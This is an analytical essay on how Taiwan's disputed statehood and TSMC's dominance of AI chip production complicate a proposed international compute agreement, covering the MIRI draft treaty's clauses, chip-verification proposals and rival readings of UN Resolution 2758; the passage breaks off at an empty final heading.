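# Taiwan's Contested Statehood and Its Place in an International AI Compute Agreement

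## Taiwan's chips, its legal position and the idea of a compute agreement

Taiwan is an island of about 23 million people off the south-east coast of China. Its official name is the Republic of China (ROC), and it has its own elected government in Taipei. The People's Republic of China (PRC), whose government sits in Beijing, claims the island as a province but has never ruled it. Taiwan also has the main factories of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the processors that train and run the world's leading AI systems.

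A compute agreement is an international agreement that limits, registers or monitors AI processors or their production. None exists as of December 2026, but researchers worried about catastrophic risks from advanced AI have drafted several. Almost any version would have to cover the chip factories in Taiwan. But states normally make treaties with other states, and most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state. Negotiators have worked around this problem in trade, fisheries, public health and nuclear inspection, though some of their solutions are more robust than others.

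### How an AI chip is made, and where

An AI chip is a processor built mainly for training or running AI models. The best-known kind is Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units). Engineers at a company such as Nvidia, most of them in the United States, design the circuit and send it as digital files to a contract manufacturer. The manufacturer's factory, or fab, prints the circuit layer by layer onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. For the finest layers it needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which draw patterns with very short-wavelength light. Some months later, the finished wafer is cut into separate pieces, the "logic" that does the arithmetic. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips from other companies' fabs, because without it the logic would sit idle most of the time for lack of data. In the last main step, advanced packaging,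 a plant mounts the logic and the memory side by side on a shared base with very dense wiring. TSMC calls its process for this CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate".

Taiwan's share of chip production differs greatly from step to step. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how inspectors might verify international AI agreements, report that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic. It also dominates CoWoS packaging, where no competitor offers a comparable scale or yield (the proportion of chips that work). Taiwan has a much smaller part in design and memory. High-bandwidth memory comes only from SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American firm Micron. Taiwan also depends on ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of EUV machines, for its most important tool.

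Those figures are for TSMC, and Taiwan's own share is somewhat lower because the company now also makes advanced chips in Arizona. The US Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2024 that Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres in 2022, and South Korea had the rest. ("10 nanometres" is the name of a generation of manufacturing technology.) That estimate includes processors for phones and laptops, so it probably understates Taiwan's share of the AI chip supply at the time.

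### A government that most states do not recognise

The ROC government ruled mainland China until 1949, when it lost a civil war to the Communists and withdrew to Taiwan. It kept China's seat at the United Nations until 1971, when General Assembly Resolution 2758 gave the seat to the PRC. Taiwan has had no UN seat since, but it has its own army, courts, currency and border controls. Its voters have elected their president directly since 1996.

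Few governments have formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan. In a November 2025 talk, *What Do Trade Agreements Say About Taiwan?*, Hsieh counts ten countries that Beijing has persuaded to switch recognition since 2016. The tenth, the Pacific state of Nauru, switched in January 2024 and left Taiwan with twelve diplomatic partners, including Paraguay, Guatemala and the Holy See.

Whether Taiwan is nonetheless a state is a question with a standard legal test. The Montevideo Convention, which the United States and 18 Latin American and Caribbean countries signed in 1933, lists four criteria:

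- a permanent population;
- a defined territory;
- a government;
- the capacity to enter into relations with other states.

Taiwan plainly has a population and a government, and its territory is clear enough in practice. The fourth criterion for statehood is harder to satisfy. Lawyers usually read it as requiring independence, which Hsieh, who teaches law at Singapore Management University, says is often the most challenging criterion for Taiwan. Yet Taiwan does conduct relations of a sort with many governments. It has nine agreements that resemble free-trade agreements, including one with the PRC, and more than thirty investment agreements.

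Whether the other governments' silence about statehood counts against Taiwan depends on one's theory of recognition. On the constitutive theory, recognition by other states is part of what makes a state, so an entity that hardly anyone recognises falls short of statehood however well it governs itself. On the declaratory theory, recognition only acknowledges that a state already exists. The Montevideo Convention takes the declaratory view, providing that a state's political existence does not depend on recognition by others. According to Hsieh, most international lawyers agree, partly because the constitutive theory has the awkward result that Taiwan is a state in Paraguay but not in France. Scholars of international relations are less willing to drop the constitutive theory, because they observe that governments care a great deal about recognition and grant it in degrees.

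The declaratory theory helps Taiwan, but it does not settle the matter. James Crawford, whose *The Creation of States in International Law* is a standard treatise, concluded that Taiwan was not a state because it had never unequivocally claimed to be separate from China. The ROC constitution dates from 1947, when the government still ruled the mainland, and for decades Taipei and Beijing each insisted on being the only lawful government of the same country. Taiwan's recent presidents have replied that the ROC is already an independent country and does not need to declare independence. This is a reasonable description of how the island functions, but a weaker answer to Crawford, because keeping the old name and constitution leaves unclear which state is claiming to be independent.

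Courts have also disagreed about Taiwan's status. In the 2000s, in litigation involving Singapore Airlines, courts in Canada and Singapore each had to decide whether Taiwan had sovereign immunity, which largely protects a state from being sued in another state's courts. As Hsieh recounts, the Canadian court found that Taiwan met the criteria for statehood and granted it immunity. Singapore's Court of Appeal instead considered what Singapore's government had intended, and held that a bilateral agreement with Taiwan showed cooperation but no intention to recognise it as a state.

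The Singaporean reasoning matters more for a compute agreement because it bears on what a government concedes by signing an agreement with Taipei. A treaty can imply recognition, but only if the government's intention is unequivocal, and the government itself usually says what it intended. Hsieh concludes that a government can sign extensive agreements with Taiwan without implying recognition, as long as it says that it upholds its one-China policy. He adds that many such agreements together still make it less clear whether the government recognizes Taiwan. On this account, the law leaves governments considerable freedom to deal with Taiwan, and politics constrains them more than the law does.

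Beijing's one-China principle is easy to confuse with the one-China policies of other governments. The principle is the PRC's position that there is one China, that Taiwan is part of it, and that the PRC is its sole legal government. Other governments' policies vary. All those that have relations with Beijing recognise the PRC as the government of China, but many chose wording that avoids accepting its claim to Taiwan. The United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, in a joint communiqué that took effect in 1979. Canada "takes note" of it, and Japan "fully understands and respects" it. Other governments endorse the principle outright. A government that has only acknowledged Beijing's claim can maintain unofficial ties with Taipei without contradicting itself, though Beijing may still object.

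Small differences in wording still matter when the American and Chinese presidents discuss Taiwan. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), President Trump told President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". This is Beijing's version of the conversation, but even if it is accurate, declining to support independence is a weaker commitment than opposing it, and it does not concede that Taiwan belongs to the PRC.

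### Compute agreements on paper

The published proposals are based on the fact that training the most capable AI systems takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to count than software. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish the rules that the parties accept, the institution that enforces them, and the technical means of checking compliance. One common rule sets a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, and requires all compute above it to be supervised. Inspectors must therefore monitor the chips in declared data centres, make sure that new chips go only to such centres, and find any hidden chips.

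Finding hidden chips is the hardest of these, which is why the factories matter so much. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, tried to locate the world's frontier AI chips using public documents and satellite images. According to figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, it matched 15.7 million of about 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. It searched only for large sites, so a determined inspectorate would do better. But satellites reliably detect data centres only above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and smaller sites look much like other buildings.

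New chips are far easier to track, since nearly all of them pass through a few fabs and packaging plants. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track chip production, three would send inspectors into fabs and two would cap output. They consider tracking from the fab onwards technically sufficient to keep new chips under control today. If tracking failed, they argue, production could be halted because so few plants are involved. They say they assess only technical feasibility and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions. Those frictions are most of the problem for Taiwan, because somebody with authority over the plants has to admit the inspectors or order a halt, and the parties to an agreement would have to deal with that authority under some name.

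### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

No one has had to choose that name yet. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time, but did not agree on any limit on compute. After the May summit in Beijing, Trump told reporters that they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which ones, he said only that they were "standard" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026).

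At the September summit in Washington, the United States and China made more definite commitments. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and says that both leaders agreed to it. Beijing's published version refers instead to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents", according to the texts in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), so the two governments evidently accepted different names for the same thing.

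The channel is for talking in a crisis. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The announcement doesn't restrict chips or provide for counting them, and the White House seems to want to keep it that way. Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A compute agreement with an international inspectorate would be hard to reconcile with that position.

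The "minimum guardrails" of November are even vaguer. According to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report that relies on Reuters, Trump told NBC News after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi thought it would be good to have guardrails, at least minimal ones. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said that they had not gone into definitions. Xinhua's account of the meeting, in Xiong, does not mention guardrails. It reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against the security risks of AI, to keep the technology under human control, and separately urged the American side to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan. AI and Taiwan were separate subjects on the agenda, and a compute agreement would combine them in one negotiation. During the same visit Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*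 (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which cites Reuters. That rule covers how armies use AI and would not change the number of chips on either side.

The existing limits on compute between the United States and China are American export controls, which Washington imposes alone. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to tighten the rules further, including for data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*,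 Ng (2026) counts AI chips and export controls among the disputes still open between the two leaders, who expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

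## What a compute agreement would require of Taiwan

One of the most detailed drafts of a compute agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has warned for many years that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles with a commentary on each. It aims to prevent, for decades if necessary, the building of superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign it. But Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they overlapped heavily, so the chip clauses are a reasonable guide to what milder agreements might contain.

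The draft sets its limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a computation. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the lower figure in about a week, and any cluster more powerful than those sixteen chips would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility.

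### How the clauses would apply in Taiwan

The preamble defines the parties as "States", and Article I allows only parties to own or operate AI chips and the factories that make them. If other governments do not treat Taiwan as a state, it cannot be a party, so it is not allowed to run the chip factories on which the scheme depends.

An Executive Council would make the main decisions. Its first members would be the United States and the PRC. It would act only by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that coordinates monitoring. Taiwan would have no vote, but neither would the Netherlands, South Korea or Japan unless the council expanded. Taiwan's position would be worse than theirs because the PRC, which claims its territory, would hold a veto. The consensus rule would give Taiwan some protection, since Washington could block council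 decisions aimed at the island.

Article VI, on chip production, matters most. The Technical Body would coordinate monitoring of memory and logic fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly, so that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the fab to a declared data centre. Where tracking is not feasible or has not been set up, production of AI chips must stop until the Technical Body declares the arrangements acceptable. The clause does not specify who would stop it, but in practice only Taipei could order TSMC to shut down a production line. Beijing could then prolong the halt by vetoing every arrangement proposed for Taiwan, though Washington could do the same to fabs in China, which might restrain both. The council could also cap the world's annual output of AI chips.

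The trade rules are just as awkward. Sales of AI chips between parties have a presumption of approval, while sales to non-party states or to "entities outside a Party State" have a presumption of denial. The quoted wording would cover Taiwan even if everyone avoided calling it a state. Under the text, Taiwan could avoid the presumption of denial only if it were treated as part of a party state, namely the PRC, which Taipei would reject.

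Chip fabs depend on imports and would soon struggle without them. If Taiwan were outside the agreement, ASML would face a presumption of denial for each lithography machine it wanted to ship to TSMC. South Korean firms would need authorisation to send high-bandwidth memory to TSMC's packaging plants, because the draft restricts exports to non-parties of any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. Becoming a party would only partly solve this, because transfers of chipmaking equipment need the council's consensus even between parties. Beijing would therefore have a veto over TSMC's new machines whatever Taiwan's status.

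Taiwan has data centres as well as fabs. Each party would have 120 days to register its large clusters, giving the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and PRC inspectors on site. PRC officials would therefore have to work in Taiwan, and Taipei and Beijing would have to agree on whether those officials counted as foreigners there.

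The draft doesn't specify who would inspect the fabs, so nationals of other countries could do it. But Article X obliges the Technical Body to give the United States and the PRC everything it receives, unfiltered. Read literally, that includes whatever inspectors learn about TSMC's manufacturing processes, despite a separate duty to protect commercial secrets. This may be the hardest clause for Taipei to accept. Article VIII would also hurt TSMC because it restricts research into better chip fabrication and more efficient AI chips, and the company keeps its lead by introducing a new generation of technology every few years.

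Article XII lets a party take "Protective Actions", ranging from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware, if it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules. Ordinary chip production would not meet that test by itself, and the draft forbids annexation and permanent occupation. Still, a party may act without the council's prior approval, and if the PRC acted, it could block the council from finding against it afterwards. Scher and colleagues regard freedom from such actions as an incentive to join, but Taiwan may not be allowed to join, so for its government the clause is closer to a threat.

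Joining would be almost irreversible for Taiwan. A party that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. For Taiwan, this would mean giving up its advanced fabs.

### The proposal to copy the nuclear arrangement

Scher and colleagues write in their commentary on the council that "Taiwan complicates our agreement concept", citing its "delicate geopolitical situation" and its share of chip production. They propose copying the trilateral arrangement under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities by agreement with Washington and Taipei. Taiwan would declare itself bound by the principles of the compute agreement and open to inspection, much as it follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without being treated as a party. They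 mistakenly say that Taiwan never signed the NPT. The Republic of China signed it in 1968, while it still held China's seat at the UN. The precedent therefore fits less well than they suggest, because Taiwan did not start outside the treaty.

A separate instrument for Taiwan is a sensible suggestion as far as it goes, and it fits the way such agreements usually work. Under the NPT, each country settles the details of inspections separately with the IAEA. Taiwan's instrument could likewise be one of many side agreements to the compute agreement.

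But unlike the IAEA, the Technical Body would answer to a two-member council on which Beijing has a veto, so any arrangement between that body and Taipei would need Beijing's agreement, or at least its silence. The proposal also leaves the trade clauses unchanged. A declaration would not make Taiwan a party, so the presumption of denial would still apply to fabs that the inspectors had approved. A short exemption for territories under equivalent inspection would fix this, but the draft does not have one.

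### Access, obligations, a voice and trade

A nuclear-style arrangement supplies only part of what might be at stake between Taiwan and a compute agreement. Four things are worth keeping apart:

- access for inspectors, who need to enter the plants, install cameras and read production records;
- binding obligations, such as a duty to register clusters or halt a production line;
- a voice in decisions on thresholds, caps and inspections;
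- the right to trade in controlled goods, which for Taiwan means selling chips and buying machines and memory.

Other governments mainly need the access and the obligations. Taiwan has more reason to care about the voice and the trade.

Inspectors' access depends on who controls the site. When a violation is suspected, Article X requires "the nation in which the site is present" to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Beijing would claim to be that nation, but of the two governments, only Taipei could let them in. TSMC could also invite inspectors without a treaty, but it could withdraw the invitation just as easily.

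Obligations make access last, and they need more detail than a declaration of principles provides. If a batch of finished chips went missing between the fab and the packaging plant, inspectors would need to know what Taipei had to do and how soon. Taipei would have to pass laws with penalties and give an agency the power to stop production. Scrap would also need rules, because every fab produces defective chips and the draft treats defective AI chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.

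The draft gives ordinary parties a limited say. They can request inspections, raise disputes, recommend amendments and attend review conferences, and the council may invite them to its debates. Non-parties get none of this. The council can also amend the agreement by its own consensus, so Taiwan might accept one set of obligations and later face another.

Trade is probably the most valuable of the four to Taiwan, and the draft makes trade depend on being a party. There is no technical reason for this, since inspectors can track a chip equally well whether or not the government where it was made has signed the main text. The danger for Taiwan is that everyone else would find it easiest to agree on access and obligations alone, leaving Taiwan under inspection with no say in the rules and no secure supply of machines.

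### The obstacle, premise by premise

The case that Taiwan's status rules out an effective compute agreement can be written as five premises:

1. An effective agreement must monitor the production of AI chips.
2. Much of that production takes place in Taiwan.
3. An agreement can bind only its parties.
4. Only states can be parties.
5. Beijing must join, and it will not accept Taiwan as a state.

If all five were true, no effective agreement could bind the place where most of the chips come from.

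Verification researchers broadly support the first premise. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that fewer than twenty plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and rate inspecting them as highly feasible within a year. Inspectors would use cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews to check that a fab had the capacity it claimed and was not making or shipping chips without authorisation. Each firm along the supply chain would document every transfer. If the agreement required monitoring features on the chips, experts would also review the designs and test a random sample of finished chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection, including of fabs, as deployable now, though labour-intensive.

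Inspectors might not always have to enter TSMC's plants. Scher and colleagues point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of former missile plants and could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, the vehicles leaving. A similar system would protect TSMC's secrets better than inspections inside the clean room. But it's harder to tell from outside what a chip can do than to recognise a missile, so gate checks alone would probably not be enough.

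The first premise holds, at least for an agreement meant to catch determined cheating, because governments could not rely only on watching how chips are used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. Three are technical and mostly concern use: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure such things as power consumption. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. This scheme still has to rule out hidden stocks of chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten list it among the proposals that would track production. Counting chips as they arrived from Taiwan would miss any that stayed on the island or went elsewhere. Even a total ban on new AI chips would require somebody to check what the fabs were making.

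The second premise holds today because TSMC dominates the production of advanced logic chips. Most AI chips use versions of its five-nanometre process, which Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run. Governments could reduce the dependence on Taiwan by building fabs elsewhere, but this would take years and make verification harder. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls the concentration of chipmaking "a governance asset" and recommends allowing chipmaking equipment only into jurisdictions likely to comply with future verification. By that standard, having so much production in one place is useful, provided that inspectors can get in.

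Most of the verification studies go little further than this. Koopmanschap and Barten name TSMC but do not discuss Taiwan's status. They leave the questions of who would run the inspections and settle disputes to future work, and concede that the sovereignty frictions they set aside may "bind earlier than technical limits". Scher and Thiergart ask readers to imagine the United States and China checking each other's compliance, which makes it easy to overlook a fab in a third jurisdiction. Neither the summary of their report nor that of Baker and colleagues mentions Taiwan.

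*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how each state declares the nuclear material in its territory and inspectors then verify the declaration. If chips were declared the same way, it is unclear who would make the declaration for Taiwan. Beijing would claim the right but has no access to the production records. Taipei could obtain the records, but many of the governments receiving its declaration would not recognise it as the government of a state.

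The third premise is true only in a narrow sense. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent, but that state can accept an obligation in writing without becoming a party. Taipei could do something similar through a declaration, a separate agreement or its own legislation. Baker writes that non-parties would have to be cautious, behind, deterred or blocked, and Taiwan could choose to be cautious.

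Parties could also work through companies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that verification authorities collaborate with chipmakers, including TSMC, Intel, Samsung and China's SMIC, which already know much about the designs they manufacture. A fab gives its customers a process design kit, the set of files they need to prepare a chip for its production lines. It could restrict the kit to customers doing permitted work. TSMC also depends on foreign machines and design software, so its suppliers' governments could make inspection a condition of sale. This route avoids the question of statehood. But a company cannot search a smuggler's warehouse or overrule its own government, so the route would work best alongside obligations that Taipei had accepted.

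Treaties can admit members that are not states. Many are open only to states because their drafters chose to limit them that way. The World Trade Organization (WTO) admitted Taiwan as a separate customs territory, and several fisheries commissions deal with it as a "fishing entity". The MIRI draft could open membership to separate customs territories by adding a few words to its preamble and adjusting later references to states, without changing any technical rule.

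Some proposals depend less on whether a participant is a state. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares an agency that would monitor particular firms and data centres, as the IAEA monitors nuclear facilities, with an earlier proposal for a body that would certify whole jurisdictions. Taiwan has data centres and is clearly a jurisdiction, whether or not it is considered a state. However, avoiding the question of statehood does not guarantee admission. One model for the certifying body is the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency of which Taiwan is not a member.

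The fifth premise makes two claims. The first, that Beijing must join, is hard to dispute for an agreement of this kind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Scher and Thiergart allow that if export controls and very strong security preserved the American lead, Washington could control the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least for a while, but that would be a substitute for an international agreement. The second claim, that Beijing will not accept Taiwan as a state, is well supported by Beijing's conduct. It does not follow that Beijing would reject every agreement that includes Taiwan, because the PRC already sits with Taiwan in the WTO and in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), where neither Taiwan's title nor its membership implies statehood.

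The third and fourth premises are the weakest, and the argument depends on both. If Taiwan can accept obligations from outside the agreement, it does not have to be a party. If a party does not have to be a state, Taiwan can join under another description. The first option requires less of Beijing, which would only have to tolerate a side agreement, but it leaves Taiwan's voice and trading rights to be negotiated separately. The second could secure both, so Beijing is more likely to resist it.

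## What UN Resolution 2758 decided and what it left open

Beijing usually cites Resolution 2758, the General Assembly's 1971 decision on China's seat, when it objects to Taiwan's presence in an international body. If a compute agreement is open to "States" and names the UN Secretary-General to receive ratifications, he will return Taiwan's papers, citing this resolution.

### The vote of 25 October 1971

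The resolution is about 150 words long. In the preamble, the General Assembly recalled the principles of the UN Charter and described restoring the PRC's lawful rights as essential to the Charter and to the UN's work. It also recognised the PRC as one of the five permanent members of the Security Council. In the single sentence that sets out its decision, the Assembly restored all the PRC's rights and recognised its government's delegates as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations". The same sentence expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", the ROC's president, from the seats the Assembly said they unlawfully held at the UN and in all related organisations. Secretary-General Thant sent the text to the Security Council the day after it was adopted (*Letter dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General*, Thant, 1971).

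The resolution's wording still matters. The word "restore" implies that the seat had belonged to the PRC all along, so Beijing did not have to apply as a new member. The expulsion clause refers to the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek, and the text does not name Taiwan or the Republic of China.

The United States and its allies had tried to prevent the expulsion with two draft resolutions. One declared that depriving the ROC of representation was an "important question", which requires a two-thirds majority under Article 18 of the Charter. The Assembly had accepted a similar rule in earlier years, including in 1969, when the vote was 71 to 48. The other draft proposed dual representation, with the PRC taking a seat and the ROC keeping one.

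According to the United Nations' record of the session, the Assembly agreed to take the "important question" draft first, then rejected it by 59 votes to 55. The United States next asked for a separate vote on the expulsion clause, which would have allowed delegates to seat Beijing without removing Taipei's delegation, but the motion failed by 61 to 51. The ROC's representative protested that the Assembly had violated the Charter's rules on expelling members, and his delegation withdrew from the proceedings. The Assembly then adopted the resolution by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. Because abstentions do not count towards a two-thirds majority, 74 votes would have been enough to pass the resolution under the two-thirds rule in the American draft, so it would still have passed if every delegation had voted the same way.

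The Assembly never voted on the rival draft, which proposed dual representation. *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, recounts that adopting the resolution settled the matter and left that draft without effect. The Assembly therefore did not formally reject dual representation, though the majority chose a text incompatible with it. The draft would have kept a delegation for the ROC, whose government still claimed to rule all of China, rather than create a seat for Taiwan as such.

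### Seat, sovereignty and participation

Arguments about the resolution often merge three questions:

- who holds China's seat at the UN;
- who has sovereignty over Taiwan;
- whether Taiwan may take part in international bodies.

A government could represent China at the UN without ruling most of it, as the ROC did for 22 years after it lost the mainland. A place can also take part in international bodies without being sovereign. Hong Kong belonged to the World Meteorological Organization and to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, while it was a British territory. The United Nations gives both examples in its *Summary of Practice of the Secretary-General as Depositary of Multilateral Treaties*, a manual on the Secretary-General's handling of treaty documents.

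The General Assembly settled who holds China's seat but made no express finding about sovereignty over Taiwan. It removed Chiang Kai-shek's representatives from the UN and related organisations without addressing whether Taiwan could return under another name or in another capacity.

### Beijing's argument from succession

Beijing's case starts from the difference between a new state and a new government. States formed when another breaks up may have to apply for UN membership, but when a revolution replaces a government, the state continues and the new rulers take over its seat, treaties and territory. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that China, which joined the UN in 1945 as the Republic of China, changed its government and name in 1949 but not its borders. On this view, the PRC inherited sovereignty over Taiwan along with everything else, and the Assembly merely gave effect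 to that inheritance in 1971.

The ministry also explains why the resolution does not mention Taiwan. It says the drafters could not properly call the delegates of the government that fled to Taiwan representatives of the ROC, because that government no longer had authority to act for China. They also could not write of expelling "the Taiwan authorities", because in Beijing's view Taiwan was never entitled to send representatives to the UN. Beijing therefore regards the omission as deliberate and as evidence for its position.

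In October 2026, for the resolution's 55th anniversary, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, made a more legalistic argument in *联大第2758号决议权威不容撼动* (2026), roughly "The authority of Resolution 2758 is unshakeable". The article gives three reasons why nobody can reopen the decision. First, the Assembly has jurisdiction over who represents a member. Second, the 183 states with diplomatic ties to Beijing have all confirmed the one-China principle in bilateral documents, and estoppel, the rule that a state may not go back on a position it has led others to rely on, now binds them. Third, more than fifty years of consistent practice, in the UN and between governments, have made the result a settled legal fact. The article also rejects both dual representation and Taiwan's "substantive participation" in international affairs as contrary to the Charter.

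The succession argument works well for China's UN seat and explains why Beijing did not need to apply for membership. It is much less conclusive about Taiwan. A new government inherits only the territory the state had, so the argument depends on Taiwan having been Chinese territory in 1949. Japan had ruled Taiwan from 1895 to 1945, and the two sides dispute whether the island had returned to China by 1949.

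Beijing offers evidence separate from Resolution 2758 that Taiwan belongs to China. In September 2026 its foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, cited the Cairo Declaration of 1943, in which China, the United States and Britain said that Japan must return Taiwan to China, and the Potsdam Proclamation of 1945, which confirmed it. She then cited Resolution 2758 for a different point, that China has only one seat at the UN, according to Global Times' *Lai authorities' distortion of UNGA Resolution 2758 exposes separatist nature* (2026). Later that month a spokesperson for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office said that the resolution had settled the representation of all China, including Taiwan, "politically, legally and procedurally", as 赵 and 张 (2026) report in *民进党当局歪曲攻击联大2758号决议 国台办回应*. Both officials were describing a decision about representation, and they differ from their critics mainly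 in assuming that the China being represented includes Taiwan.

Estoppel is the weakest of the newspaper's three grounds. It might bind a government that endorsed Beijing's claim outright, but governments that chose more guarded wording, such as the United States and Canada, made no commitment on sovereignty to go back on.

### The case that the text settles only the seat

Taipei bases its argument on what the resolution omits. In a statement reported by 張 (2026) in *2758號決議隻字未提台灣! 外交部籲聯合國勿配合中國消滅中華民國*, Taiwan's foreign ministry said that the resolution neither confirms that Taiwan is part of China nor authorises the PRC to represent Taiwan in the UN system. The ministry holds that only Taiwan's elected government can represent it there. Taipei repeats this argument each year in its campaign to join the UN, which it launched again on 1 September 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan launches annual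 campaign for U.N. inclusion*, 2026).

Washington reads the resolution in much the same way. Mark Lambert, a State Department official, said in April 2024 that it had changed who occupied China's seat, but that Beijing "mischaracterizes and misuses" it by treating it as proof of an international consensus behind the one-China principle (Taipei Times, 2024). A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in April 2021 stated more explicitly that the Assembly did not address the representation of Taiwan's people and took no position on Taiwan's relationship with the PRC (quoted in Global Taiwan Institute, *Resolution 2758 and the Fallacy of Beijing's UN "One China" Principle*, 2021).

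Taiwan's foreign ministry also lists Japan, Britain, Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, Sweden, Belgium, the Czech Republic and the European Union among those that have publicly rejected Beijing's reading. Some of these rejections came from governments and others from parliaments, whose motions usually do not bind the government that would sign a treaty.

Jacques deLisle and Bonnie Glaser set out the legal case at length in *Why UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 Does Not Establish Beijing's "One China" Principle*, a 2024 study for the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published a rebuttal, *How Glaser misinterprets UNGA Resolution 2758* (2024), which describes the study as a link in a chain connecting American officials, academics and media. The German Marshall Fund isn't disinterested, because Taiwan's foreign ministry and its office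 in Washington paid for another of its reports on the subject, *Exposing the PRC's Distortion of UN General Assembly Resolution 2758*, though the fund says the opinions are the authors' own. That funding is a reason to check the study's argument against the resolution itself, which is only 150 words long.

A stronger objection to Beijing's reading is that the Assembly can decide whose delegates to seat but has no general power to decide who owns territory. The International Court of Justice settles territorial disputes, but only when the states concerned accept its jurisdiction. According to a U.S.-Asia Law Institute commentary, the Assembly would have exceeded its authority if it had tried to resolve Taiwan's status in 1971, as Beijing's reading implies it did.

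In 1971 the PRC's supporters also insisted, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's own paper, that the Assembly was only deciding who was entitled to an existing seat, not admitting or expelling a member. This argument helped them avoid the two-thirds rule, but it is in tension with Beijing's wider claims today, because the narrower the question was, the less the answer can have settled about territory. Beijing can reply that the Assembly did not need to rule on Taiwan because Taiwan was already Chinese. In that case, the resolution adds nothing to the sovereignty claim, which has to rest on the wartime declarations and other evidence.

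Taipei's argument has gaps too. Its foreign ministry says that the 1951 San Francisco peace treaty superseded the wartime declarations and did not give Taiwan to the PRC. The second claim is true, since Japan gave up the island in the treaty without naming a recipient. But the treaty did not give Taiwan to the ROC either, so Taipei has to rely on other grounds, chiefly its long rule of the island and its elections. Even if the resolution leaves Taiwan's participation open, it gives Taiwan no right to join any organisation, and each organisation still applies its own admission rules.

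### What the UN has done since 1971

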